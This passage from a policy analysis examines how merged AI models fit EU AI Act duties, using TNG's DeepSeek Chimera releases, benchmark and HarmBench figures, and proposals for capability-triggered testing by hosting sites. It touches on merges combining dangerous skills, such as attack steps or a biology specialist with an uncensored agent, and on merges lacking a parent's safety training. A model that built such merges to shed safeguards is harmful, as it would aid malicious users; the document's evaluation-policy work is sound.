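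The choice of benchmarks matters most when parents have different skills. In the earlier two-step attack, each parent is strong at one step and the merge is fairly good at both. If the benchmarks cover both steps, the merge beats each parent on one of them, so neither parent can serve as its reference. If they cover only breaking in, the merge scores below the stronger parent at that step, and that parent seems to qualify as the reference even though the merge completes far more attacks. A developer who wants to use this rule for a merge should test every step, and the whole task too if possible.

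The rule also has limited reach because it applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Most people who merge models don't have to get an outside evaluation, so being allowed to skip one makes no difference to them.

### What the Chimera releases told users

The DeepSeek merges that Klagges and colleagues studied led to two public models from TNG Technology Consulting, a Munich company. DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, released in April 2025, combined R1 with V3-0324. Its model card on Hugging Face links to the research paper but gives no test results of its own. The successor, R1T2, followed in early July and added a newer version of R1 as a third parent.

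R1T2's card is more detailed. The table gives some of the results from Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-TNG-R1T2-Chimera* page.

| Test | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 | R1T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.4% | 79.8% | 91.4% | 82.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 68.4% | 71.5% | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 44.9% | 52.0% | 71.6% | 64.4% |
| Invented claims (lower is better) | 8.0% | 14.3% | 7.7% | 5.5% |

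R1T2 scored between its parents in mathematics, science and coding, and made up fewer claims than any of them. These results fit the prediction that a merge won't be more capable than its best parent. But TNG Technology Consulting took most of the parents' scores from published figures instead of measuring them again, and the card lists no tests of biological or cyberattack capability. It does cite results from SpeechMap, a site that tracks how readily models answer controversial requests. R1T2 was more reserved in those results than the first Chimera but less reserved than R1-0528. TNG's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) describes the model as "generally well-behaved".

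The table also shows why a test for significant change needs a rule about which parent is the original. In mathematics, R1T2 scored 23 points above V3-0324 but 9 points below R1-0528. Under a test based on compute, TNG would not count as the provider, whichever parent the Commission chose as the original.

Both cards refer users to guidelines on risks and proper use that Microsoft wrote for another model, MAI-DS-R1. The guidelines rule out malicious use and recommend human review, content filters and monitoring, which is sensible advice for almost any model. But Microsoft had given MAI-DS-R1 extra safety training. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* page reports that harmful requests on HarmBench succeeded 20.9% of the time with MAI-DS-R1 and 44.1% with the original R1. The Chimeras have the original R1 as a parent, not MAI-DS-R1, so users can't assume that the Chimeras have MAI-DS-R1's safeguards.

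TNG, which made R1T2, also recommended that users in the EU either check that they complied with the AI Act or stop using the model there after 1 August 2025. This was more cautious than the rules for general-purpose models required, because those rules apply to providers rather than ordinary users, and providers of models already on the market had until 2 August 2027 to comply. The advice left users to work out the legal position of a merge that TNG understood far better than they did.

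### Light duties or tests triggered by capability

The Commission favors light duties because many European businesses adapt existing models instead of building their own. A spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that businesses making only a small modification should not be "unduly burdened". Most merges are harmless, and a small firm that had to pay for a biological-weapons assessment before publishing a better customer-service model would probably give up. Compute is also easy to estimate in advance, whereas a rule based on capability would require people to test a model just to learn whether the rule applied. Heavy duties might encourage people to hide which parents they used, which would make dangerous merges harder to trace.

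The case for triggering tests by capability is that compute is almost useless as a warning sign for merges. A compute-based rule is simple to follow, but it ignores nearly all merges and can't distinguish a merge of two writing assistants from a merge of a biology specialist and an uncensored agent. If the parents' results decided which merges needed testing, capability tests could catch the biology merge without burdening the writing one.

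Screening every merge could be feasible. At 90 minutes for a 1,000-question test on a consumer graphics card, testing all 14,455 merges that Wei and colleagues counted would take one card about 21,700 hours, or thirty cards about a month. This assumes models with about 7 billion weights, and larger ones would take longer. But the estimate is based on mathematics problems, which usually take longer than multiple-choice questions, and a hosting site could skip merges whose parents all score far below the trigger.

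A fairer division would give each party the work it can do. The person who merges would publish which parents, merging rule and settings they used, which takes minutes. Developers of capable parents would publish trigger scores and warn about skills that could be dangerous in combination. The hosting site would run quick tests of knowledge and refusals on merges that those warnings cover. Only the few merges with worrying results would need hands-on tests, by the parents' developers or by a public body such as the AI Office. The site should send those results to that body privately, because a public ranking would show malicious users which merge to download.

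This arrangement would still miss private merges and merges whose uploaders lie about the parents. It would also need funding for the tests and someone to set the thresholds. But the Commission could keep its existing criterion for modifiers, which already refers to a significant change in capabilities or systemic risk. For merges, it could replace the one-third compute indicator with the results of a short test.
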